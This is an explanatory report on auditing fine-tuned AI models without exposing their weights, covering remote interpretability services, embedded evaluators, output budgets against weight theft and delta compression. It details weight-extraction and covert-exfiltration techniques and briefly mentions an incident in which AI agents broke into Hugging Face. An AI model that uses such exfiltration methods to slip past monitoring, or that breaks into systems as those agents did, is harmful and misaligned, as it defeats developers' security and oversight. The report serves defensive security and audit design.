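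NNsight is an open-source extension of PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, describes how NNsight works with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service that the US National Science Foundation supports.

The researcher writes code in the usual PyTorch style, but instead of running it immediately, NNsight records each operation as a node in an "intervention graph". A node might read the residual stream after layer 20, add a vector to it, or average it over tokens. The researcher sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. The server carries out each operation at the right point in the model's run and returns only the values the researcher marked with `.save()`.

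For example, an analyst might want to measure how far the toy layer's output extends along (0.45, 0.89), the direction in which fine-tuning moved it. The graph would read the output, take its dot product with that direction and save the result. For the input (3, 1), the server would return 4.02 from the base model and 5.14 from the fine-tune. The difference, 1.12, is the activation of latent B in the crosscoder example, and the analyst gets it without receiving either output vector.

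The graph limits what comes back only if the server restricts what a researcher can save. NNsight can read gradients and parameters as well as activations, so a graph that saved a weight matrix would give the researcher part of the model. This is harmless with Llama, whose weights are public, but a developer with a secret model would have to refuse such requests. The developer would also have to cap the activations that a graph can save, since enough of them may reveal weights too.

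Running the operations beside the model also saves time. On an ordinary research cluster, the researcher has to load the model first, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that setup time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. They also compared NDIF with Petals, a peer-to-peer system for running large models. The two performed about equally at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations, because less data had to be transferred.

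In April 2026, NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, listed models including Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-OSS-20B. NDIF also offered to deploy models on demand, "including checkpoints", which a comparison of training stages needs. The Activation Difference Lens would suit this kind of service well, because each model's graph has to save only five average vectors. A crosscoder needs storage and a training loop that outlast any single run of either model, so a developer would probably have to build more software around the graph.

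### Training through an API

Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines, is a service for fine-tuning. Under the division of work set out in Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service's documentation, the user's computer runs a simple training loop and needs no graphics processor, while the company's servers hold the model. The loop mostly uses four calls:

- `forward_backward` runs the model on the user's data, applies the user's loss function and computes gradients.
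- `optim_step` uses those gradients to update the trained weights.
- `sample` generates text.
- `save_state` saves the current state of training.

Earlier fine-tuning APIs accepted a user's data but applied the provider's training algorithm. As Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* explains, Tinker's smaller building blocks let the user assemble most of the usual algorithms, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Tinker stores all updates in a LoRA on the company's server, so the user never handles the underlying model's weights.

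As of May 2026, Tinker supported open-weight models from one billion to more than a trillion parameters and offered only LoRA training. Users can download their trained LoRA through a signed link, according to Thinking Machines' *API Reference*. A LoRA trained on a secret base model wouldn't run without that base, though it could still be worth stealing.

Tinker is most useful for the first stage of Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which trains thousands of LoRAs with known topics. The next stage is harder because it trains a second adapter on a model that already has one, and the calls above work on one LoRA at a time. None of them returns activations, which rules out crosscoders. Tinker can return the log-probability of each token it samples, but *Diff Mining* and amplification also need scores for the tokens the model didn't choose.

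The design doesn't require any of this. Redwood Research points out that a similar interface could easily train all of a model's weights, but the provider could then no longer save money by processing several users' LoRAs together. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a service that offers both LoRA and full-weight training. The service also has a call that runs a model forward without computing gradients, which users can use to get reference log-probabilities. Logit-based diffing needs something similar.

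### A crosscoder job from start to finish

A job that trains a crosscoder on two protected checkpoints would need more than either service provides. Its request form might look like this:

```
models   checkpoint A and checkpoint B, each identified by a hash
text     approved collection, 200 million tokens, chat markers included
read     residual stream after the middle layer
train    BatchTopK crosscoder, 32 latents per number in the stream,
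         about 100 latents active per token, three random seeds
check    latent scaling on 50 million tokens
label    the 200 most one-sided latents
steer    20 latents chosen from the first report, plus 20 random ones
return   two reports
```

The analyst can identify a checkpoint exactly, without seeing it, by its hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if any weight changes. The form gives the layer and the dictionary size in relative terms. The server can fill in the actual numbers, so the analyst doesn't have to learn how many layers the model has or how wide its residual stream is, which a developer may consider secret.

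The job should run on a collection of approved text. Excerpts will appear in the report, so the collection shouldn't contain private conversations. The analyst should be able to add texts that pass an automatic check, for example to test a suspected trigger. The server then applies the chat template and records the exact tokens each model received. If the models also write some of the training text, as in Delta-Crosscoder, their answers can go straight into the collection, and the analyst sees only the excerpts that appear in the report.

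**Activation cache.** For two models the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one layer's activations take up about 13 terabytes. They stay on the server, which deletes them after a fixed period. Keeping them for a few weeks lets the analyst train another crosscoder with different settings without running the models again. At 40% of the processors' peak speed, running both models over the text takes roughly 230 H100-hours, which would cost under $500 at $2 an hour. Stopping each run at the middle layer would halve that cost.

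The server trains the crosscoder three times with different random seeds, because Jiralerspong and Bricken found that some latents appear in one run but not in another. It then uses latent scaling to identify shared concepts that only look specific to one model. The analyst gets the reconstruction error for each model, the number of latents that never fire, and the number of latents in each class.

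**Automatic labelling.** A language model on the same server reads the texts that activate each selected latent most strongly and writes a short label. A label can sound convincing and still be wrong, so the program tests it by having a second language model use it to predict which of several unseen texts activate the latent. The report includes the label, its score on this test, the latent scaling ratios, the number of seeds in which a similar latent appeared and three short excerpts. Each latent takes up about a kilobyte, so the first report is 200 kilobytes.

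**Steering tests.** The analyst reads the first report and sends back the index numbers of 20 latents. The server steers both models with these and with 20 random latents for comparison. With Kassem and colleagues' nine prompts and eleven strengths, this produces up to 7,920 answers, or about 6 megabytes of text. This text is the most sensitive part of the job because a steered model may write something dangerous. The server can have another model grade all the answers, then return 880 average grades, one for each combination of latent, model and strength, with a small sample of the answers that pass a filter.

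The analyst never receives the crosscoder, because its decoders describe the internal geometry of both models. If the analyst later wants to test another latent, the server can use its stored copy.

### Fixed operations or custom code

A developer could offer the whole job above as a form with a few settings, which is easier to secure than a service that runs other people's code. The table shows how much of each main diffing method fixed operations could cover.

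| Method | What runs inside | What comes out | Are fixed operations enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-delta decomposition | Subtraction and SVD of each matrix; the fine-tune on a large set of texts | Singular values, short descriptions, flagged texts | Yes |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Thousands of small training runs, training of the adapter, then questions to the fine-tune | A phrase or sentence | Yes, if the interface can combine two adapters; Yoshida and colleagues' version needs custom code |
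| Crosscoder | Both models on the same text, dictionary training, labelling and steering | Labels, scores, excerpts and graded answers | Yes for published versions; a new loss function needs custom code |
| Activation differences | Both models on 10,000 texts, averaging, then three ways of reading the averages | Lists of tokens and steered answers | Yes |
| Stage comparisons | Every checkpoint on the same text, with averages or one shared SAE | A curve for each latent across the stages | Yes for averages and a shared SAE; fine-tuning an SAE in stages needs a longer script |
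| Logit methods | Both models on the same text, with ranking or amplified sampling | A list of 100 tokens, sampled answers or an estimated rate | Yes, with a sampler that can combine two models' logits |

Weight-delta decomposition is the only method here that has to do arithmetic directly on the two sets of weights, and it is also one of the easiest to offer as a fixed program. Custom code is necessary mainly for changing a method, so an auditor applying a known method needs much less freedom than a researcher developing a new one.

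### Do interpretability researchers need the raw weights?

Redwood Research guesses that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading AI companies do so by running scripts on machines that can read the weights. These researchers could save a copy of the weights among the other large files their work produces, or take the weights out in fragments. An interface like Tinker would remove that opportunity for most projects. The main exception on Redwood's list is interpretability, which still needs detailed access to the weights of the most capable models.

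Several people who replied to the post thought this exception was too broad. One estimated that researchers could do a significant majority of interpretability work on frontier models if they were allowed to record and add to residual-stream vectors, even at a single layer. Another said that the field had largely replaced complicated changes to attention with simple operations on the residual stream. These operations are easy to attach to an ordinary inference server, and that commenter had never noticed them slowing it down. Because the server processes several users' requests together, it would have to limit each user's operations to activations from that user's own prompt.

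Others objected that the analysis has to happen near the model, because researchers commonly train SAEs on 500 million activations or more, which is too much data to send to a user. The user then has to submit some kind of program. Tinker avoids this problem because the user's code runs on the user's own computer. NNsight accepts only simple operations, and one commenter said its engineers saw little risk that someone could use them to run malicious code. The commenter added that accepting these operations still gives an attacker far more to work with than accepting no code.

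For diffing, the evidence mostly supports the commenters. Four of the six rows in the table need activations or logits, and DIT needs training calls. Redwood's claim holds in the narrower sense that Tinker's existing calls are not enough, but that doesn't mean a person needs the weight files. Research on new methods is harder to do this way, and there a compromise may be better than a complete ban on direct access. Redwood argues that even if 10% of researchers kept direct access, security staff could watch those few cases much more closely.

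### What the analyst gives up

The most obvious drawback is slower exploration. A researcher might make twenty changes to a script in an afternoon, but if each change needs a day's review, they take twenty working days. An analyst can avoid some of the delay by developing the script on an open model and submitting only the finished version. For several other kinds of research, Redwood suggests using small models or very early checkpoints that are not very capable. "Early" here has to mean early in pretraining, not post-training.

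Debugging is also harder for someone who can't see the tensors (the arrays of numbers inside the program). Suppose a bug adds a chat marker to one model's input but not to the other's. Every comparison from that point on pairs the wrong tokens, and the crosscoder may return many one-sided latents that look like an exciting result. A researcher who could see the tensors would soon notice that one was longer than the other. A protected job should therefore return token counts and average vector lengths. It should also run the whole procedure on two copies of the same checkpoint as a control, since any one-sided latents found there must come from the software.

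A menu of approved methods can also become outdated quickly. An auditor whose contract allowed only the original 2024 crosscoder, with its L1 penalty, would have kept reporting mostly false differences after Minder and colleagues published their correction in 2025. A developer who offers a fixed menu should commit to a process for adding methods, with a deadline for the security review.

Going through an interface may also use computing power less efficiently. Redwood notes that sending data back and forth over a network adds delay, but that a shared service can process several users' requests together. It doesn't know which effect is larger.

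Lastly, the analyst has to trust that the server ran the checkpoints named on the form. Solaiman and colleagues warn that the models behind an API can change without notice, and a developer under investigation might have a reason to substitute one. Some checks are possible:

- The developer can publish hashes of its checkpoints before the audit begins, and confidential-computing hardware can sign a record of which file and program it loaded.
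- The analyst can send the same prompts to the job's checkpoint and to the public product and compare the token probabilities, allowing for small numerical differences and hidden system prompts.
- An outside party can supply a LoRA with a secret behaviour, have the server add it to a checkpoint, and see whether the job finds it.

A hash proves that the file hasn't changed since the developer published the hash, but not that customers are using the same model. A successful test with a planted behaviour shows that the software works on that pair of checkpoints, but the developer could still swap the files in the next job.

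### What outside researchers have asked for

The idea of giving outsiders controlled access to closed models predates most of these methods. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to learn what access different kinds of safety work need. They divide access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and "meta" access to things like training data and saved checkpoints. Inspecting and modifying internals both include "custom function insertion", which lets researchers run their own computations on a model's internal values.

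Researchers have sometimes abandoned projects because they couldn't get access to a suitable model. Interpretability was among the fields that needed the most access, and its researchers often needed to both read and modify a model's internals. Structured access aims to give each project the minimum access it needs, so a developer doesn't have to offer everyone the same interface.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers. Its core features would include logits, fine-tuning, stable versions, clear information about which model the researcher is using, and access to families of related models, including ones fine-tuned differently. These features would cover the logit methods and much of DIT, but they don't include activations. Bucknall and Trager expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability produced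 reliable, standard evaluation methods. Crosscoders and the Activation Difference Lens aren't standard methods yet, but they make the case for such access stronger than it was in 2023.

### What the embedded evaluators get

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave one reason for wanting this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators had often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argued that such tests could not have caught problems like the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Diffing has the same limitation if the analyst gets only the finished model.

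Anthropic's arrangement is the broader of the two. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six team members have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can talk to the team as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

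The exception for architecture matters for diffing because a single saved activation vector reveals the width of the residual stream. A form that specifies the layer and dictionary size in relative terms, like the one above, would let an evaluator request a crosscoder without knowing that width. An evaluator with the same access as an employee may still be unable to read the weights, because a company may keep them from most of its employees too.

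OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors get internal resources such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms vary a good deal:

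| Assessor | Published access | What this could mean for diffing |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Its researchers use their own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's staff monitor and debug training | The closest match to diffing with activations |
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints, with training data and tools for independent tests | At least comparisons of behaviour between stages |
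| METR | Sampling from relevant checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with records from training | Comparisons of text between stages |
| Transluce | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and some of its own tools | Comparisons of text; more would depend on which tools OpenAI allows |

The first three rows follow OpenAI's announced terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Goodfire has the clearest access to internals of the assessors, but he thinks its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which would make its work the least like an outside audit.

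Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on OpenAI's devices for six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or refused and how this affected its conclusions. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would keep many of the most interesting comparisons between checkpoints out of a public report, although the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

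Evaluators have asked for much more access than a menu of fixed jobs would give them. METR published a post in July on the access that outside investigators might need after an AI agent defies its instructions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in October METR said independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The article also notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. A ready-made job server would make it harder for OpenAI to claim that diffing is technically infeasible.

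Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo also can't publish something it learned in a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an employee told Apollo that a job had run on the right checkpoint, Apollo couldn't publish that assurance without a formal attestation or its own confirmation.

In these negotiations, the companies have worried most that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A server that logs every job could replace some of that supervision. It wouldn't end the arguments over publication, because the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can include what a company considers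 a trade secret. A crosscoder report is likely to cause such an argument, since a list of what fine-tuning changed also partly describes how the company trained its model.

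## How much of a model could leave in the results of a diffing job?

Keeping the weights on a server stops an analyst from copying the files, but detailed enough output can still reveal the weights. The toy layer is an extreme case. The fine-tune's output is (2.1, 0.2) for the input (1, 0) and (1.2, 1.4) for (0, 1). These are the two columns of its weight matrix, so an analyst who can choose the inputs and read the raw outputs gets all four weights from two runs.

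A real network's weights are far harder to work out because the network has many layers with nonlinear steps between them. How much of the model a diffing job reveals depends on the size of the result and the kind of information it contains.

### What the size of a result rules out

A file can't hold more information than its length allows. The first crosscoder report in the previous section takes up 200 kilobytes, or 1.6 million bits. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B has about 250,000 parameters for each of those bits, so the report can contain at most a tiny part of the model. RAND also notes that the terabyte size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. In May 2025, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among its security measures. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) says these limits are meant to prevent theft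 of the entire weights.

Results should be compared with the compressed size of the weights, though, because a thief could compress the weights before taking them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model to a sixteenth of its original size while keeping it usable, and they think a factor of 100 may be possible. A cautious developer of a model this size would therefore compare results with about 8 gigabytes instead of 810.

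Counting bits can rule out only the theft of a whole model. It doesn't protect small secrets such as a model's architecture, which RAND points out an engineer can carry out in their head. If bulk activations leave, it can't rule out whole-model theft either, because a crosscoder job's activations take up 16 times as much space as one model's weights. Much of that data may be redundant, so the activations don't necessarily contain the weights.

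The file's size also matters if someone has tampered with the job. A genuine crosscoder for this model takes up about 69 gigabytes and contains neither model's weights, but a tampered program could put a compressed copy of the model in a file of that size and label it a crosscoder.

### What permitted outputs have revealed

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary API access could reveal exact information about a commercial model's parameters. For under $20, the researchers recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. The attack works because the final layer turns a residual vector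 into a score for every token in a vocabulary much larger than the vector's length.

Around the same time, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096. It also showed that logits can reveal certain kinds of model update, which is a limited form of model diffing.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond one layer. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that layer would hold about 0.5% of the parameters. The 2024 result is still a standard reference. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language models sold as services, cites it as its example of stealing weights through an API.

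Logits can also help someone imitate a model without recovering its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to copy a "teacher" model's outputs. The teacher's logits contain information about answers it could have given but didn't. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests distillation on models from *AuditBench*. Students trained on the teacher's logits picked up its hidden behaviours much faster than students trained only on its text. They also produced confessions to these behaviours more often, especially for behaviours that rarely appeared in the training data.

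Restricting a job to harmless texts may therefore not limit what the logits disclose. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a GPT-2 teacher memorised random pairings of sequences and labels. A student trained on the teacher's outputs for some of the sequences could correctly label some of the others, even though the pairings had no pattern to learn. The models were small and the data artificial, so the size of the effect in a large model is uncertain.

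Returning only the highest logits reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the top 20 logits are enough to predict, better than chance, many attributes of the input that the prompt didn't ask about. This worked with as few as 100 examples.

### What activations reveal

The clearest leak from activations is the text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, in the usual transformer design, different prompts almost always produce different internal states. It uses this to reconstruct exact prompts by checking which candidate token would produce each recorded state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem using only last-layer states. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that stores or transmits these states is effectively handling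 a lossless copy of the user's input.

This matters little when a diffing job uses an approved collection of public texts, which the analyst can read anyway, but a great deal when it runs on customers' conversations or on answers from a checkpoint without refusal training. Deleting the text and keeping the activations would not make such data anonymous. Checking candidate tokens requires running the model, so an outsider who had activations from a secret model, but not the model itself, would have a harder task.

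There is less evidence about recovering weights from internal values. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) tested an attacker who can feed chosen vectors into one MLP block of a transformer and read its raw outputs. The attacker recovered the directions of most of the block's first-layer weights, and 87% to 91% of them closely matched the true ones. Hasan and Vassilev then fitted the remaining parameters from further outputs and put the copied block into the original model, which made the same prediction as before more than 92% of the time.

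Those models were small image classifiers with four blocks and a width of 64. Many current language models use gated MLPs, which the attack doesn't cover. For a first-layer matrix of 8,192 weights, the attack read about 524,000 output numbers, and the total grows with the cube of the width. At the width of Llama 3.1 405B, it would have to read about 18 terabytes for one block. An output budget would stop it long before then, although a better attack might need much less output.

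A crosscoder's recordings differ because they come from ordinary text and the analyst doesn't choose the vector that enters a block. An analyst gets close to the conditions of the attack only if one job is allowed to both write arbitrary vectors and return raw activations. Carlini and colleagues suggested that API providers could offer two particular features but refuse requests that combine them, because their attack was ten times cheaper when a customer could use both together. A diffing server could likewise allow steering that returns text, or recording that returns averages, but not steering that returns raw activations.

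*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents software that exports internal values from a running model and slows large batches of work by only 0.4% to 6.8%. That slowdown is too small to protect a developer against the export of activations, so the developer needs an explicit rule about which values may leave the server.

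### Ranking the results

The table lists the main kinds of result, roughly ordered by how much they disclose. The sizes are for models like Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, with numbers stored at 16 bits.

| Result | Size | What it discloses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written finding | A few KB | What the training changed | Argument only |
| Labels, scores and excerpts for 200 latents | 200 KB | The same in more detail, plus some of the texts | Argument only |
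| Five averaged vectors | 164 KB | The model's width and the average direction of the change | Tests on narrow fine-tunes |
| Left singular vectors, 20 for each of two matrices per layer | 165 MB | The number of layers and the output directions that training changed most | Steering tests on small models |
| Complete low-rank factorisation of the same changes | 0.5 GB | A compressed version of part of the weight delta | Follows from the algebra |
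| Full logits from both models at 30,000 positions | 15 GB | The width, the final layer and material for training an imitation | Tests on commercial and small models |
| Trained crosscoder | 69 GB | How both models represent concepts at one layer | Argument only |
| Raw activations for 200 million tokens | 13 TB | The texts, and possibly something about the weights | Proof and tests for texts; for weights, only small image models with broader access |

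The size of the results is an imperfect guide to risk. The left vectors from singular value decomposition are only part of the delta, so in the toy layer, someone who has only (0.45, 0.89) can't rebuild the delta. They can if they also have the right vector and the singular value.

For the large model, the complete factorisation is about three times the size of the left vectors. Anyone with the base model can add the factorisation to the matching matrices to approximate the effect of fine-tuning on them, so a thief who has the base model would probably prefer it to the crosscoder. The crosscoder is more than 130 times larger than the factorisation, but it can't produce text and is of little use without access to a model.

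The left vectors also carry risk, because steering with them can weaken a model's safety training. Steering requires write access to the model's activations, so a developer should consider what else the recipient of a vector is allowed to do.

### A budget for one project

Suppose the developer treats 8.1 gigabytes as the size of the smallest usable copy. As an arbitrary safety margin, it limits the combined results of all diffing work ever done on the model to a tenth of that, 810 megabytes. If ten projects share this limit equally, each gets 81 megabytes.

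One project runs the crosscoder job from the previous section twelve times with different settings. It also requests the averaged vectors from the Activation Difference Lens for ten fine-tuned checkpoints.

| Result | Size of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder report | 200 KB | 12 | 2.4 MB |
| Full text of the steered answers | 6 MB | 12 | 72 MB |
| Five averaged vectors | 164 KB | 10 | 1.6 MB |
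| Whole project | | | 76 MB |

The project just fits within the budget, and the steered answers use nearly all of it. If the server instead returns average grades and a sample of 100 answers from each job, the total falls to about 5 megabytes. A single set of left singular vectors would use twice the project's budget.

This budget assumes the worst case, in which every bit that leaves is stolen weight data. An honest report contains almost none, but the budget is based on file length because a computer can always measure that and can't easily tell how much weight data a file contains.

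A limit on each job would not be enough by itself. With a cap of 10 megabytes per job, 810 jobs could export 8.1 gigabytes. One account running ten jobs a day would need 81 days, and ten cooperating accounts would need just over eight. The server therefore has to keep one running total of the data exported from the model across all jobs and users. That total should include data from every checkpoint in the same training run, because their weights may be so similar that pieces of one help to reconstruct another.

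Carlini and colleagues discuss this problem for public APIs. A provider that limits queries per user can't stop someone with many accounts unless it pools everyone's queries, which creates privacy risks. Keeping a shared total across analysts is easier for diffing because a developer would probably know each analyst by name and have a contract with them. But one team's large request can leave less for another. The developer could also use up the allowance on its own work and then tell an outside auditor that none is left.

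A cumulative budget works best alongside a limit on speed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can respond, leaks over days or weeks that a security team could interrupt, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time they finish. A daily limit gives the security team time to act, but if it resets every day and nobody keeps a total, a patient thief can take the model a little at a time. Neither limit does much to protect a weight delta small enough to fit within the allowance.

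### What each restriction costs the analyst

Averaging over many texts hides the details of each one, but it can also hide what the job was meant to find, as happened when the Activation Difference Lens was used on ordinary chat tuning. An analyst could partly undo the averaging by asking for the average over 10,000 texts and then the average over all but one of them. Storing the averages in BF16 makes this harder, because one text contributes 0.01% of the average and neighbouring BF16 values differ by at least 0.4%. A safer rule is to refuse jobs whose collections of text are nearly identical.

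Rounding makes results smaller but may not make them safe. Hasan and Vassilev rounded each output to four decimal places, and the average match between the recovered directions and the true ones fell from about 0.92 to 0.33. When the attacker adjusted to the rounding, the match returned to 0.92. Adding random noise gave similar results. A developer who tests rounding only against an attack that doesn't adjust to it will overestimate its protection. Rounding can also remove information an analyst needs. Minder and colleagues require one latent scaling ratio to be below 0.2, but ratios of 0.16 and 0.24 both become 0.2 when rounded to one decimal place.

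A fixed result format can shrink the output far more. The steering job produces 880 average grades. If each is the average of nine whole-number grades from 1 to 5, it can take only 37 values, so all 880 carry less than 600 bytes of information, compared with 6 megabytes for the full answers. But a fixed format records only what its designer thought to ask about. A grade for refusals would have recorded that the steered GPT-OSS refused to give a sandwich recipe, but not that its reason was copyright. Including a small sample of full answers could capture unexpected details like this.

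Someone who has compromised the server can also hide data in free text. Rinberg and colleagues detect this by checking whether the claimed model would have generated the same tokens from the same random seed. They estimate that with this check, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check would need adapting for steered models, and it doesn't cover outputs that reveal weights by design, such as a file of singular vectors. For those, a second isolated server could repeat the job and compare the results, which would roughly double the computation. Small numerical differences between runs would complicate the comparison.

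Detection can still miss very small leaks. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), some attacks that hid a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, the 7,920 steered answers could carry about 6 kilobytes, which is enough for an encryption key but far too little for a model.

Human review works better for words than for numbers. A reviewer who spends one minute on each latent can check 200 labels in under three and a half hours, but reading 7,920 steered answers at 15 seconds each would take 33 hours. A reviewer could not tell by reading a list of 16,384 decimals whether it is an average activation or a disguised piece of a weight matrix, so files like that need automatic checks or should stay on the server.

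These costs and benefits of human review are estimates, not experimental results. Researchers in this area generally test defences under realistic conditions less often than they test attacks. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluated defences on production services at less than half the rate of attacks. Review also lets the developer withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it a security risk. An outside auditor could ask for a log of every result the reviewer withheld, with its size, type and the reason for withholding it.

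## How small can a weight difference be made?

An output budget sized to protect a whole model may not protect the weight delta, because the delta can be compressed to a hundredth of the model's size or less. An uncompressed delta takes up as much space as the model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, that is 1,342 gigabytes in BF16, at 2 bytes per parameter.

A delta is easier to compress than a model because whoever uses it also has the base model. The file only has to record what training added, which may take much less than one 16-bit number per parameter.

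### Training a small delta from the start

For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the two thin matrices of a rank-r LoRA together have this many entries:

r(d_in + d_out)

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 LoRA for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 entries, or 0.78% as many. In BF16, the delta for this matrix shrinks from 34 megabytes to 262 kilobytes. A LoRA's size grows in proportion to its rank, and developers can save more space by applying LoRA to only some matrices.

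For *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 1,742 model repositories from Hugging Face. Of these, 388 (22%) held adapters such as LoRAs, but they made up only about 0.1% of the data. The adapters averaged 52 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the other models. A 52-megabyte adapter would fit within the 81 megabytes that the previous section's example budget gave to one project, although that budget was for a much larger model.

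The saving is only useful if LoRA can learn what full fine-tuning can, and *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt this. It cites research in which LoRA did significantly worse than full fine-tuning on mathematics and programming. It also found that fewer than 20% of 2,307 models on a public leaderboard were reported as using only LoRA.

Since then, Tinker has relied on LoRA, which suggests that LoRA is good enough for many customers but doesn't show that it matches full fine-tuning on every task.

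Reinforcement learning may need especially few trained parameters. In 2026, researchers reported improving a model's reasoning by training just 13. In BF16, those 13 numbers would take 26 bytes, though anyone using them would also need the fixed recipe that spreads them across the model's matrices. This result fits the hypothesis that training mainly teaches a base model when to use reasoning steps it already has. Teaching a model a large body of new facts would presumably take a larger weight difference.

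### One bit per weight

A developer has to choose LoRA before training begins. BitDelta, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, compresses the delta from a full fine-tune after training has finished. For each matrix, it keeps only the sign of every entry in the delta Δ and one number α, the average size of the entries:

Δ̂ = α · sign(Δ)

The toy layer's delta has entries 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. All four are positive and their average is 0.225, so BitDelta replaces each with 0.225. For the input (3, 1), the compressed delta changes the base model's output by (0.9, 0.9) instead of the true (0.5, 1). For the input (2, −1), it changes the output by (0.225, 0.225), although the fine-tuned and base models give the same output. In a matrix with thousands of columns, many of these errors can cancel out.

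BitDelta then adjusts the α of each matrix to bring the compressed model's logits closer to those of the original fine-tune. This step uses 800 short passages of ordinary web text and takes about ten minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The adjustment matters a lot. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Llama 2 70B scored 44.8 and its chat version scored 52.8. With a one-bit delta, the chat version scored 41.6 before the adjustment, below the base model, and 51.4 after it. In Liu and colleagues' main results, one-bit versions stayed within about three points of the original fine-tunes on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fine-tunes came from supervised training, reinforcement learning and training on longer texts.

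A higher score in these tests can mean that the one-bit version is a less faithful copy of the fine-tune. Fine-tuning lowered Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K from 37.8 to 32.8. Before the adjustment, the one-bit version scored 38.8 because it had lost part of what fine-tuning did. After the adjustment, it scored 31.5, close to the fine-tune's score.

Liu and colleagues also tried to convert full deltas to LoRA form by keeping only the largest components of their singular value decomposition. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-128 version takes the same space as one bit per weight, because 128 × 8,192 numbers × 16 bits equals 4,096 × 4,096 bits. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. MT-Bench scores the quality of a model's conversational answers. For all three compressed versions, they tuned the remaining numbers to match the original model's logits.

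| Version | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.6 | Not reported |
| Original chat model | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| One-bit delta | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Rank-128 delta | 11.8 | 5.85 |
| Rank-16 delta | 5.1 | 4.99 |

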